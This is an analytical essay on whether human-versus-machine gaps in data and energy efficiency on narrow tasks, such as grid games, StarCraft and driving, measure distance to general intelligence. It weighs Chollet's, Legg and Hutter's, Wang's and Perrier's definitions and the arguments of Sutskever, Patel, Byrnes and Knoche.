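# Whether efficiency on narrow tasks indicates progress toward general intelligence

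## What is compared, and what the comparison is supposed to show

People learn many tasks from little data, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have often needed far more data and power. Scientists have quantified this difference since the 1950s and still disagree about what it means. Some take the size of the gap on a particular task as a measure of how far machines are from general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Others think the gap measures resource use, rests on an unfair comparison, or has no bearing on generality.

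One such number comes from a small grid game called Zelda. The player sees coloured squares without labels or instructions, and has to find out which square it controls, what kills it, and which object it must carry to another to finish the level. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people needed a median of 62 moves to win a level for the first time. A Double DQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error and was trained only on this game, needed 23,940, or 386 times as many. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model that got no training on the game and learned it from the running record of its own play, needed 54. The comparison slightly favours both machines. The language model played a text version with some general hints about how such games work, and the medians exclude levels that a player never won, which were most of the levels for the Double DQN.

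The disputed inference takes a ratio like 386 and reads it as a distance: a system needs X times more data or energy than a person on task T, so it is correspondingly far from general intelligence. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, states it about as plainly as anyone. Bouchard calculates that people learn the strategy game StarCraft II more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar, a system from the laboratory DeepMind, and argues that general intelligence is far off because it requires fast learning. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, run the same inference on energy. They estimate that brains compute about 900 million times more efficiently than present hardware, and conclude that energy alone makes a superhuman machine highly unlikely with current chips. (Their ratio sets a brain against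 a supercomputer simulating brain tissue in fine biological detail, which is a long way from an AI system doing a job.)

Applied to Zelda, the inference puts the Double DQN hundreds of times below a person and the language model slightly above one. Some part of this reasoning must be wrong, and it helps to define exactly which two quantities the ratio compares.

### The quantities

Data efficiency, which machine-learning researchers usually call sample efficiency, is how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. The usual example is the teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) compares this with the millions of trials that self-driving systems go through.

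Researchers can measure it from either end. *PlayTrain* (2026), which presents a framework for generating small video games, fixes the skill: how many training steps does a learning program need to match what people score in 100 seconds of play? On one game the answer was 1 million, on another 81 million. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) fixes the experience instead, at about two hours of play per game, and compares scores on a scale where random play counts as 0 and a practised human as 1:

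(agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

A result of 1.2 on this scale means that the agent outscored the human after a similar amount of practice, not that it learned 1.2 times faster.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), in which the ARC Prize Foundation introduces a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, defines action efficiency as the number of turns a player needs to solve a new environment on first contact. Because each move brings one new observation, this is a form of data efficiency, but it ignores computation, since reasoning between turns is not counted. The foundation's earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, which seems too hasty. An agent described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) writes search programs in Python and uses them to plan long runs of moves. It matched or beat the human move count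 on 66% of the levels it cleared, but its move count excludes all of that searching.

Energy efficiency is how little energy a system uses to learn a task or to perform one, and those two amounts are separate. It also differs from data efficiency. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* attributes the brain's advantage in data efficiency to circuits that the genome lays down before any experience, and its advantage in energy efficiency to neurons that fire rarely and tolerate noise. Samuel Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, points out that many methods for learning more from each real example do so by computing more per example, through imagined practice or synthetic data. A system improved in this way needs less data but may well use more electricity.

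The inference also depends on what is meant by a narrow task, breadth and transfer. A narrow task has a fixed format and a fixed goal, like one video game or one family of puzzles. Chess is narrow, and LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss a $30 gadget that beats most people at it. Breadth is the range of different tasks that one system can perform. The gadget has almost no breadth, while an accountant who also drives and cooks has a good deal. LeCun also concludes from the gadget that human intelligence is itself specialised, and that the word "general" overstates its range. Transfer is the use of what a system learned on one task to learn or perform another, as when a Spanish speaker picks up Italian quickly. A system can have breadth without transfer, because it could learn a thousand skills one at a time without any of them making the next easier to learn.

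Priors are whatever a learner knows, or has built into it, before it meets the task, such as that keys open doors, ladders are for climbing and spikes hurt. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such knowledge helps people by redrawing a simple platform game so that its objects, ladders and platforms were no longer recognisable. The rules and the shortest route stayed the same. People's average time to finish rose from about 2 minutes to about 20, and many said they could win only by memorising the layout.

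### When the counting starts

Much of the disagreement over data arises because people count a learner's experience from different points in its history. The count can include pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from broad data before anyone adapts it to a use. People disagree about whether the nearest human counterpart is childhood alone or childhood plus evolution. The count can instead include only what the learner needs afterwards to learn a new task, like an adult's first week in a new job. Or it can include only what the learner uses to perform a task it already knows, like the same adult's thousandth commute.

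The Zelda figures compare learners with very different prior experience. The Double DQN had no pretraining, so its 23,940 moves include learning to interpret the screen. The people had 19 to 36 years of life experience before their 62 moves, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been trained on an enormous body of text before its 54. Averaged over the games, Botos and colleagues found that the Double DQN took about 64 times as many moves as people to win a level for the first time. For further wins on the same level, which measure skill after learning, the medians were 189 moves for the Double DQN and 32 for people, a ratio of about 6.

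People can also disagree about the middle stage while describing the same models. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, argues that pretraining cannot excuse the gap, because each new professional skill still takes hundreds of human experts writing examples and marking schemes. Knoche replies to this kind of argument that a pretrained model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt. Both can be right because they are counting different things. Patel is counting the data that developers use to build a skill into a model's weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. Knoche is counting in-context learning, in which the model adapts to material in its prompt without changing its weights. Neither count exactly matches the human case, since a person who learns a notation still knows it the next day.

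Energy comparisons have the same problem. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compares the energy a brain uses over a lifetime of learning with the energy used to train and run large models. This is a fair way to compare total energy use, but it gives no figure for a single task.

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of test:

- Games under a fixed experience budget, such as Atari 100k, which allows an agent about two hours of play on each of 26 games.
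- Small-corpus language learning, in which a model gets roughly as many words as a child hears (about 100 million by age twelve, on Knoche's figure) and then sits tests of its language.
- Abstract puzzles, such as the ARC-AGI series, in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples or by experiment.
- Energy per task on a chip, in which engineers measure the power that a processor draws on a set job. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (2026) notes that brain-inspired chips run on milliwatts, while projections for chips as complex as the human cortex reach kilowatts or megawatts.

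### What a reliable proxy would need

A proxy is something people measure because they expect it to track something harder to measure. Four things would have to be true for an efficiency gap on a narrow task to be a good proxy for the distance to general intelligence.

The quantity would have to be well defined for both brains and machines. The mathematician John von Neumann met this difficulty in an early numerical comparison of single components, in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). He estimated that the brain used about 10 watts across some 10 billion nerve cells, or a billionth of a watt each, compared with about a tenth of a watt for a transistor and 5 to 10 watts for a vacuum tube. A nerve cell therefore used 10⁸ to 10⁹ times less power than an artificial component. The artificial components were 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster, so the brain performed about 10⁴ times as many operations for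 the same energy. Von Neumann warned against trusting this ratio because brains do many slow things at once, while computers did fewer things quickly in sequence. Some steps cannot begin until others have finished, so one kind of work does not simply convert into the other.

Data ratios are no steadier. Bouchard puts AlphaStar's practice at 60,000 years of play and Knoche puts it at 13,300, and the smaller figure would cut Bouchard's ratio from over 2,500 to under 600. Measuring time instead of games can reverse the comparison. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists sample efficiency among the main challenges on the way to general intelligence, yet also describes the board-game program AlphaZero as a much faster learner than human champions, because it trained for days and they trained for years. Priors matter as much as units. In a smaller experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a game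 in about 3,000 key presses, but needed about 6,500 once the researchers had changed its artwork. A learning program took about 4 million either way, so the new artwork cut the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Knoche concludes that sample efficiency has no clear meaning until one specifies the priors, and this evidence makes that hard to deny.

To argue from an efficient system to an imminent general one, one must also show that efficiency on narrow tasks brings generality with it. The program EMPA, which also played in the study by Botos and colleagues, is a counterexample. It won levels after about 312 moves on average, while the Double DQN needed 4,657, because its designers had given it the vocabulary in which the games' rules are written. That vocabulary is useless outside games of that sort. Being made of neurons doesn't guarantee generality either. *Brain-inspired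 energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions small groups of living cells in a dish that have played video games, and nobody credits those with general ability. A defender can reasonably answer that efficiency counts only when the designers have not built the solution into the system, but then the test must also measure how much prior knowledge the system was given.

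The pessimistic argument, that general intelligence is far off because current systems are inefficient, holds only if generality requires efficiency. Bouchard thinks it does, because the world keeps changing and because many skills leave almost no data. There are hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions, for instance. Patel thinks the data gap is real and huge, but also presents the opposing argument that a company can train a model very wastefully once and spread the cost over billions of uses, which no one can do with a human trainee. How much inefficiency matters then depends largely on how many important tasks are common enough to train for in advance.

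Finally, a smaller efficiency gap would have to mean that general intelligence is closer. *ARC-AGI-3* comes close to assuming this when it says the benchmark series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence, although it adds that the gap is a moving target which calls for new versions of the test. But an efficiency ratio compares two learners today, whereas the distance to general intelligence depends on research that nobody has done yet. A thousandfold gap might close with one good idea or last for decades. Knoche illustrates this with Bouchard and the researcher Steven Byrnes, who both believe that current algorithms lack something fundamental. Bouchard infers that general intelligence is far away, while Byrnes expects that the missing algorithm, once someone finds it, could run on a single gaming graphics card.

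Four views have developed on these questions. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, holds that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, so a gap in learning efficiency is itself a gap in intelligence. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), an influential paper by Brenden Lake and colleagues, argues that people learn fast because they build models of objects, causes and goals, and that machines' need for much more data is a symptom of lacking that ability. A third view treats inefficiency as an expense, so a system that needs a thousand times the data can still end up with the same abilities if someone pays for it. The fourth view is that no single narrow task can show generality, however efficiently a system learns it, because only performance across many different tasks can show that.

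## The view that intelligence is efficient learning

It is reasonable to conclude that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because they must have learned the game using abilities that would have worked on many other things too. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this inference fails for machines, because developers can give a machine the skill without those abilities. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but building it produced neither a machine nor knowledge that generalised beyond similar board games.

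Chollet describes two ways developers can "buy" skill. The first is to build the knowledge into the program themselves. An engineer who solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program has shown intelligence, but the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. The second is to supply training data. A program could store every situation it meets along with a good response, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. It would never cope with anything very different from what it has stored, yet it could in principle master any video game, because a game can supply unlimited practice.

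Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the game Dota 2. It beat top human players in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, players well below champion level found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

Chollet therefore proposes to measure how efficiently a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skills across a range of tasks. Most people who quote ratios between humans and machines use a looser definition of efficiency.

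### The definition step by step

Chollet separates an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces. For example, a training algorithm that can learn games is an intelligent system, and the finished network it produces for one game is a skill program. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the process that made it. In the formal set-up, the system trains on a task by responding to a series of situations, which Chollet calls a curriculum, and getting feedback on its responses. It then outputs a frozen program, which has to handle new situations without the system's help.

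Before measuring anything, an evaluator chooses a scope, the set of tasks that count. For each task, the evaluator also sets a skill threshold, above which a program has solved the task, and a value that reflects how much solving it matters.

The remaining terms rest on algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a string of symbols, H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, whereas a long random string has no short recipe. H(s | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when x comes free as an input. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the threshold on a task. Then:

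- Priors = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] ÷ H(S). This is the fraction of the solution that the system contains before training starts. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task barely counts.
- Experience = the sum, over all training steps, of [H(S | system at that step) − H(S | system at that step, new data)] ÷ H(S). Each step adds only information that is both relevant and new to the learner. If a fast learner picks up everything in ten steps and then sits through ninety repeats, its experience is ten steps' worth. A slow learner that needs all hundred steps accumulates experience on all of them.
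- Generalization difficulty = H(S | best training program, initial system) ÷ H(S). The "best training program" is the shortest one that would have performed perfectly during training. The term gives the fraction of the solution that neither this program nor the initial system supplies. (Chollet's prose calls it the fraction "explained" by them, but the formula gives the part left unexplained, and the rest of the argument needs it that way.)

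Generalization difficulty is the least intuitive of these. Suppose a learner has to label points on a line, and its training data label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". If the test point is −0.1 and the correct label is "true", the rule fails. A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, although it is longer. Chollet argues that the shortest rule that fits the training data can leave out information the test requires, and that the more it leaves out, the harder the task is to generalize on.

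The definition puts these together:

Intelligence = average over tasks of { value × threshold × Σ [ probability of curriculum × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ] }

The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a system that gets there under only half of the likely curricula receives roughly half the credit. A second version of the formula replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill the system can reach. The score is zero if the difficulty is zero, however fast the system learns, so a system that learns a game in five minutes scores zero if the test only repeats what it practised.

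### Three learners and a specialist

In an invented example, three systems finish with exactly the same skill at a single task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The example sets value times threshold to 1 and assumes that each system goes through just one curriculum.

| | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
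| Pre-programmed system | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The fast and slow learners both start with 100 relevant bits, get another 400 from training, and must cover the remaining 500 by generalising. The slow learner keeps forgetting what it learns and needs the same information several times, so its experience adds up to 1,900 bits and its score is a quarter of the fast learner's. The designers of the pre-programmed system wrote 900 of the 1,000 bits into it. This lowers its score because its priors increase the denominator and also leave very little to generalise, which reduces the numerator.

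If the scope widens to 100 tasks of equal value, a specialist might learn one of them with priors of 0.05, experience of 0.15 and a difficulty of 0.80, which gives a score of 4.0, but be unable to learn the other 99. A generalist might score 0.25 on every task. The specialist is 16 times as efficient on its own task, but it averages only 0.04 over the whole scope, and the generalist's average is about six times as high. With these numbers, the generalist has the higher average whenever the scope contains more than 16 tasks.

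Chollet's definition of intelligence requires more than efficiency on a single task. By that definition, the 386-fold ratio between the Double DQN and people on the game Zelda is not a measure of the gap in intelligence, because it counts moves instead of relevant information, leaves out what the players knew beforehand, and covers only one game.

Chollet's definition counts narrowness against a system only if the evaluator imposes a wide scope, a problem he does not fully resolve. The specialist loses only because the evaluator fixed the 100 tasks in advance and gave a zero for any task a system could not learn. But Chollet also uses "scope" to mean the valuable tasks that a given system can learn, and the specialist's average over those tasks would still be 4.0. His rules for fair comparison require that both systems can learn the same tasks, to the same threshold, from similar priors.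 An evaluator following those rules could compare the specialist and the generalist only on the task they share, where the specialist wins.

### Universal intelligence, which ignores computing costs

An older definition builds in the wide scope from the start. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and take "wide" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its total reward is limited. An agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and rewards. Its intelligence is:

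Υ(agent) = Σ over environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured in the bits needed to describe it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

Deep Blue does badly on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations. This learner picks the best action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise, and it can exploit at least some pattern in almost any environment. Here Legg and Hutter agree with Chollet that excellence at one task is weak evidence of general intelligence.

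Unlike Chollet, who puts prior knowledge in the denominator of his formula, they do not lower an agent's score for what it knew beforehand. They have less need to, because a developer can prepare a machine for one game but not for every computable environment.

The formula has no term for computation, processor time or energy. The agent with the highest possible score, a theoretical construction called AIXI, could not run on any computer. Legg and Hutter defend the omission by arguing that resource limits in a definition of intelligence are "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are unavoidable, every agent faces them anyway, so the definition need not mention them. But if someone overcame them by discovering a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities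 more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter do consider intelligence per unit of computing a key goal for the field, but they treat it as a separate quantity, which they call efficiency of intelligence.

The rat seems to me the best argument in this whole dispute against counting watts, but it does not work against counting data.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends partly on how quickly an agent learns, because slow learners miss rewards. In one of their example environments, an agent earns a reward each time it switches between two actions, and the reward halves every turn. An agent that works out the pattern on the tenth turn has already missed more than 99% of the available reward. Low data efficiency can therefore reduce an agent's score under this definition too, but low energy efficiency cannot.

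### Definitions that include scarcity

Other researchers include resource limits in their definitions of intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes general intelligence as the capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) ties intelligence to finite energy, time, memory and dissipation (energy lost as heat), so it does not count a huge random table as intelligent merely because it contains many states. Efficiency plays quite different roles in these definitions.

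Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, starts from Legg and Hutter's measure and makes it less universal. "Pragmatic general intelligence" is an agent's capability to achieve goals in environments, weighted by a chosen distribution over both. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" is the same capability normalised by the computing resources the agent uses. Goertzel then adds a separate measure of the degree of generality to distinguish general AI from narrow AI, which suggests that efficiency does not by itself imply breadth.

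Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system is finite, so it has to manage its memory and processing. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and late answers lose their value. It is also open, so nobody restricts in advance what it may have to deal with. The definition treats scarcity as a condition the system works under and does not measure performance relative to resources used, so a system would not become more intelligent by using half the electricity.

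Wang also counts a system as adaptive if it sensibly adjusts to its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes, such as an animal's instinct or an ordinary program's fixed procedure. In a stable environment, a fixed system is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one. This nearly reverses the inference from narrow efficiency to general intelligence, since a system may need very few resources to do one unchanging job because it doesn't have to adapt.

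*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) shares Chollet's view that intelligent agents must handle tasks nobody foresaw, but prefers Wang's sense of "adapt". *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would better match how people use the word "intelligent" for animals and human experts. This correction seems fair, because it would be strange to call a system highly intelligent if its adjustments almost never helped.

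Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, does make energy part of a ratio:

Φ = power ÷ Σ (weight of task × performance on task)

The denominator is a practical substitute for Legg and Hutter's measure, with a finite list of tasks in place of all computable environments. A lower Φ is better. Perrier derives a lower bound on Φ from Landauer's principle in physics, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. If intelligence requires irreversible operations such as overwriting memory, and each operation can yield only a limited amount of intelligence, then no machine can use fewer than a certain number of watts per unit of intelligence. Perrier assumes this link between intelligence and irreversible operations, and acknowledges that it is unclear how far the assumption generalises.

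One of Perrier's examples separates energy use from learning. A neural network runs the same test with the same weights on an ordinary processor, a graphics chip and a brain-inspired chip. It has learned the same things from the same data each time, but Φ falls from one chip to the next because the hardware wastes less energy.

Dividing by performance also lets narrow systems do well. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with a weight of 0.01. A chip that draws 0.01 watts and does one task perfectly scores 0.01 on the task list, so it uses 1 watt per unit of intelligence. A person who runs on 20 watts and performs at 0.9 on every task uses about 22 watts per unit, so the chip is about 22 times better by this measure. Perrier acknowledges that specialised systems can achieve lower values at the expense of flexibility. Φ measures what Legg and Hutter call efficiency of intelligence. It is useful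 for comparing machines of similar breadth, but a low value doesn't indicate generality.

### Objections and replies

Chollet's priors, experience and difficulty all depend on algorithmic complexity, which no program can compute for every string. The logician Yuri Gurevich (2024) raises this problem in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence*. No program can even approximate complexity to within a fixed error. Complexity also depends on the programming language used for the shortest program. Theorists usually ignore this because switching languages changes complexity by at most a constant, but Chollet divides one complexity by another, and adding a constant to both can change the ratio. In Gurevich's example, a difficulty of 1/100 becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, in a language where every program is a million bits longer.

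The same trick changes the ranking in the table of three learners. If 1,000 bits are added to every complexity, the fast learner scores 3.0, the slow learner 0.75 and the pre-programmed system 1.1. The pre-programmed system now ranks above the slow learner, though none of the systems has changed. The effect is smaller for long solutions. If the solution in Gurevich's example were a billion bits long, with 10 million left unexplained, an extra million bits would raise the difficulty only from 1% to 1.1%.

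Gurevich's former student replies that one could fix a single language, chosen to contain as little built-in information as possible, and Gurevich grants this in principle. Legg and Hutter, whose measure has the same problem, defend it more generally by distinguishing a definition from a test. Randomness is a sound concept, for example, even though nobody can check a sequence of digits for every possible regularity. If it were defined as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Gurevich doesn't think Chollet's approach really depends on the mathematics, which can serve as inspiration. That may be right, but then the formula can't be used to settle a close comparison between two actual systems.

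Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, try to make the idea computable. To calculate their "g-index", they have a system write programs in a purpose-built language, in which each program is a network of ready-made blocks. They score a program by how closely its structure matches a reference solution, and estimate a task's difficulty from its distance to the nearest tasks in the training set. This produces numerical scores, but the scores depend on one language and on somebody's reference solutions.

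The choice of scope is a harder problem, because better mathematics would not solve it. Chollet says that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective", and recommends tasks that matter to people. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but human bodies are useless in most of the universe, and Chollet thinks human minds are similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule of thumb. Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. Their scale also involves a choice, because it favours simple environments. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does not accept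 that justification. With either approach, how far a system is from general intelligence depends partly on which tasks someone chose to count.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that learning efficiency is not what people mean by intelligence. Children learn better than adults in many studies, so the definition implies that people grow less intelligent with age. AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, so the definition would make them far more intelligent than people. Learning curves can also cross, so one student may learn faster up to 90% mastery and another faster after that.

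Chollet's formula already accounts for some of these objections. Memorising involves no generalization difficulty, so it adds nothing to the score. The formula uses a fixed skill threshold because learning curves can cross, although the two students may still swap places if the evaluator changes the threshold. The example of children is harder to answer. A defender can say that a six-year-old cannot learn tax law or surgery at all, and so scores zero on much of an adult scope, but this again makes the verdict depend on the scope. Chen also wrongly describes Chollet as assuming unlimited data. Chollet says that unlimited data is one of the things developers use to raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent.

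The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, in a reply that Gurevich prints, asks what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Gurevich similarly doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, though he accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful target for research, not as the "one true" definition. But the usefulness of a definition is not evidence that an inefficient learner will fail at the things people care about. That is an empirical question, and Chollet treats it as one when he asks that any good benchmark demonstrate a statistical link between success on it and success on a range of real-world tasks. The ARC puzzles, which he designed to put the definition into practice, have to meet the same standard.

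"Efficient" in Chollet's formula refers only to information. He lists computation, time, energy and risk as things that other versions could include, and says that information efficiency is often a proxy for energy and risk efficiency. This is plausible for an animal, because every extra trial uses energy and may expose it to a predator. It is much less plausible for a machine that can compute all night on one example, and the formula does not penalise a system for doing so. The brain's low power consumption, about 20 watts, does not raise its score either. Chollet's definition therefore does not support Stiefel and Coggan's argument from the energy gap. It gives some support to Bouchard's argument from learning speed, provided that the gap in learning speed remains after priors are properly counted and holds over many tasks besides StarCraft.

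## The view that the data gap shows something is missing

Chollet defines intelligence in terms of learning efficiency, so a gap in efficiency is by definition a gap in intelligence. Lake and colleagues instead argued that machines need so much data because they don't build models of objects, causes and goals as people do. If they are right, more data may hide this deficiency without fixing it. The program EMPA, which learned games far faster than the Double DQN, partly fits their explanation. But its designers supplied its model of how the games work, so its results show that such a model helps, not how a machine could build one itself.

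In 2016 this criticism applied most naturally to networks that learned a single task from scratch. A large language model starts with more written knowledge than any person has, so defenders of the view now have to explain what it still lacks.

### Two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company SSI, tried to do that in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He started from the puzzle that the models of the time did very well on hard tests but still made elementary mistakes in use. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, and when asked to fix that one, bring back the first.

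His explanation compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises the proof techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate variations on them. Like Chollet, he distinguishes a high score from whatever produced it. He also predicts that a learner who needed less practice has something, which he calls the "it" factor, that will help with other work too. He says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

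Evolution might explain the difference instead. Sutskever accepts this for movement and vision, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, and he suspects that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that if people learn those reliably too, they probably have a better learning method, not just better starting knowledge.

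The experiment by Dubey and colleagues complicates this inference. Video games are as recent as programming, yet people took ten times as long to finish one when the researchers disguised its objects, so quick learning of a new invention can still depend on old knowledge. Some of that knowledge is itself learned in childhood, though, since nobody is born knowing that keys open doors. A defender of Sutskever can ask what learning method let a child learn that from so little data.

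Sutskever suggested that a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going, may be part of what is missing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model may work through thousands of steps before its answer is graded, and that single grade is the feedback for every step. People often get feedback sooner. A chess player who loses a piece learns something from it before the game ends, and a teenager learning to drive can feel that a turn went badly without being told. Sutskever suspects that emotions provide some of this feedback in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve little puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks.

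But he also thinks that training can achieve anything a value function can, only more slowly. A value function would therefore narrow the data gap but not fix the poor generalisation that he considers fundamental. He has ideas about how to fix that too, but declined to discuss them in public. He is confident that a solution exists because people are an example of one, though he adds that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make the problem harder.

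### The price of one more skill

In June 2026, Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* extended the argument to learning after pretraining, where starting knowledge matters less. If the enormous amount of text in pretraining only does for a model what evolution and childhood do for a person, then the model can be fairly compared with an educated adult by how each learns something new. An adult can learn a new programming language by taking a course, while developers still hire hundreds of specialists to add a professional skill to a model's weights.

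They need the specialists because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does now and then. If the model never produces a correct answer, there is nothing to reward. Once it sometimes succeeds, it can learn by repetition. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model attempts the same task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

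The total number of attempts is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of attempts at each. To take invented numbers, a student who does 200 exercises twice each makes 400 attempts. A model that attempts each of 10,000 tasks 500 times makes 5 million, which is 12,500 times as many, and none of that difference comes from pretraining.

Patel also points to how specific the purchased data is. The suppliers, which earn billions of dollars a year, advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger papers, and consultants to draft market research templates. If practice at one kind of office work carried over well to the next, developers would have less reason to buy data for each skill separately.

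However, developers may buy more data than a model needs. Knoche notes that laboratories have rarely tried to get the most out of each example, because fresh data was usually cheaper. A company that can afford 1,000 attempts may use them all where 100 would have been enough, or may be paying to raise reliability from 90% to 99%. Its spending therefore gives only an upper limit on how much data the model needs.

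Robots are better evidence for Patel, because spending money has not given them the skill. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations by such operators, but according to Patel, their systems still could not do complex, open-ended physical work in June. A wish to save money can't explain that failure, although the robots' lack of a human sense of touch and balance might explain some of it.

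Patel also makes the broader claim that recent progress came mainly from more and better data and that learning itself has hardly become more efficient. One piece of evidence is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel reasons that rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy training tricks that way, so data must account for most of the progress. This argument seems weak, since methods also spread through papers and through staff who change employers.

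*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a more direct test, which Patel ran with Princeton student Jerry Han. They compared training texts and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that the texts explained more of the improvement in pretraining. But the texts had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering them and at generating synthetic ones. A model needs less text when the text is better chosen, so part of what Patel counts as better data is also a gain in data efficiency.

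### An upbringing for a machine

Patel removes the effect of prior knowledge by starting the count late, while Steven Byrnes gives the machine prior experience of its own. He agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with the vast mileage behind a self-driving car, because the teenager also has years of other experience. He imagines a general learning algorithm that spends the equivalent of 18 years roaming virtual worlds such as Minecraft, watching YouTube, reading books and doing whatever else its designers think useful, and then gets about 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes argues that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he thinks somebody would already have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

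This comparison is better than the usual one because it holds experience roughly equal and tests only the last step. It doesn't control for brain size or what the genome supplies, so a failure would not prove that the algorithm is what's missing. The remark that somebody would have done it already is an argument from silence.

Knoche replies that a system that could learn this way might be too big for a car's computer, which would give car companies a reason not to build it. EfficientZero V2 is a program that learns games by planning inside its own model of them. Knoche puts the chance at about 60% that a hugely enlarged version could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware.

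Even if Knoche is right, the machine falls well short of the standard Byrnes set. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times the teenager's 30. Knoche also concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for learning on the job in a way that carries over to new situations. The size of a car's computer limits only what a company can sell, because a laboratory could run the same system in a data centre and test it in a simulator.

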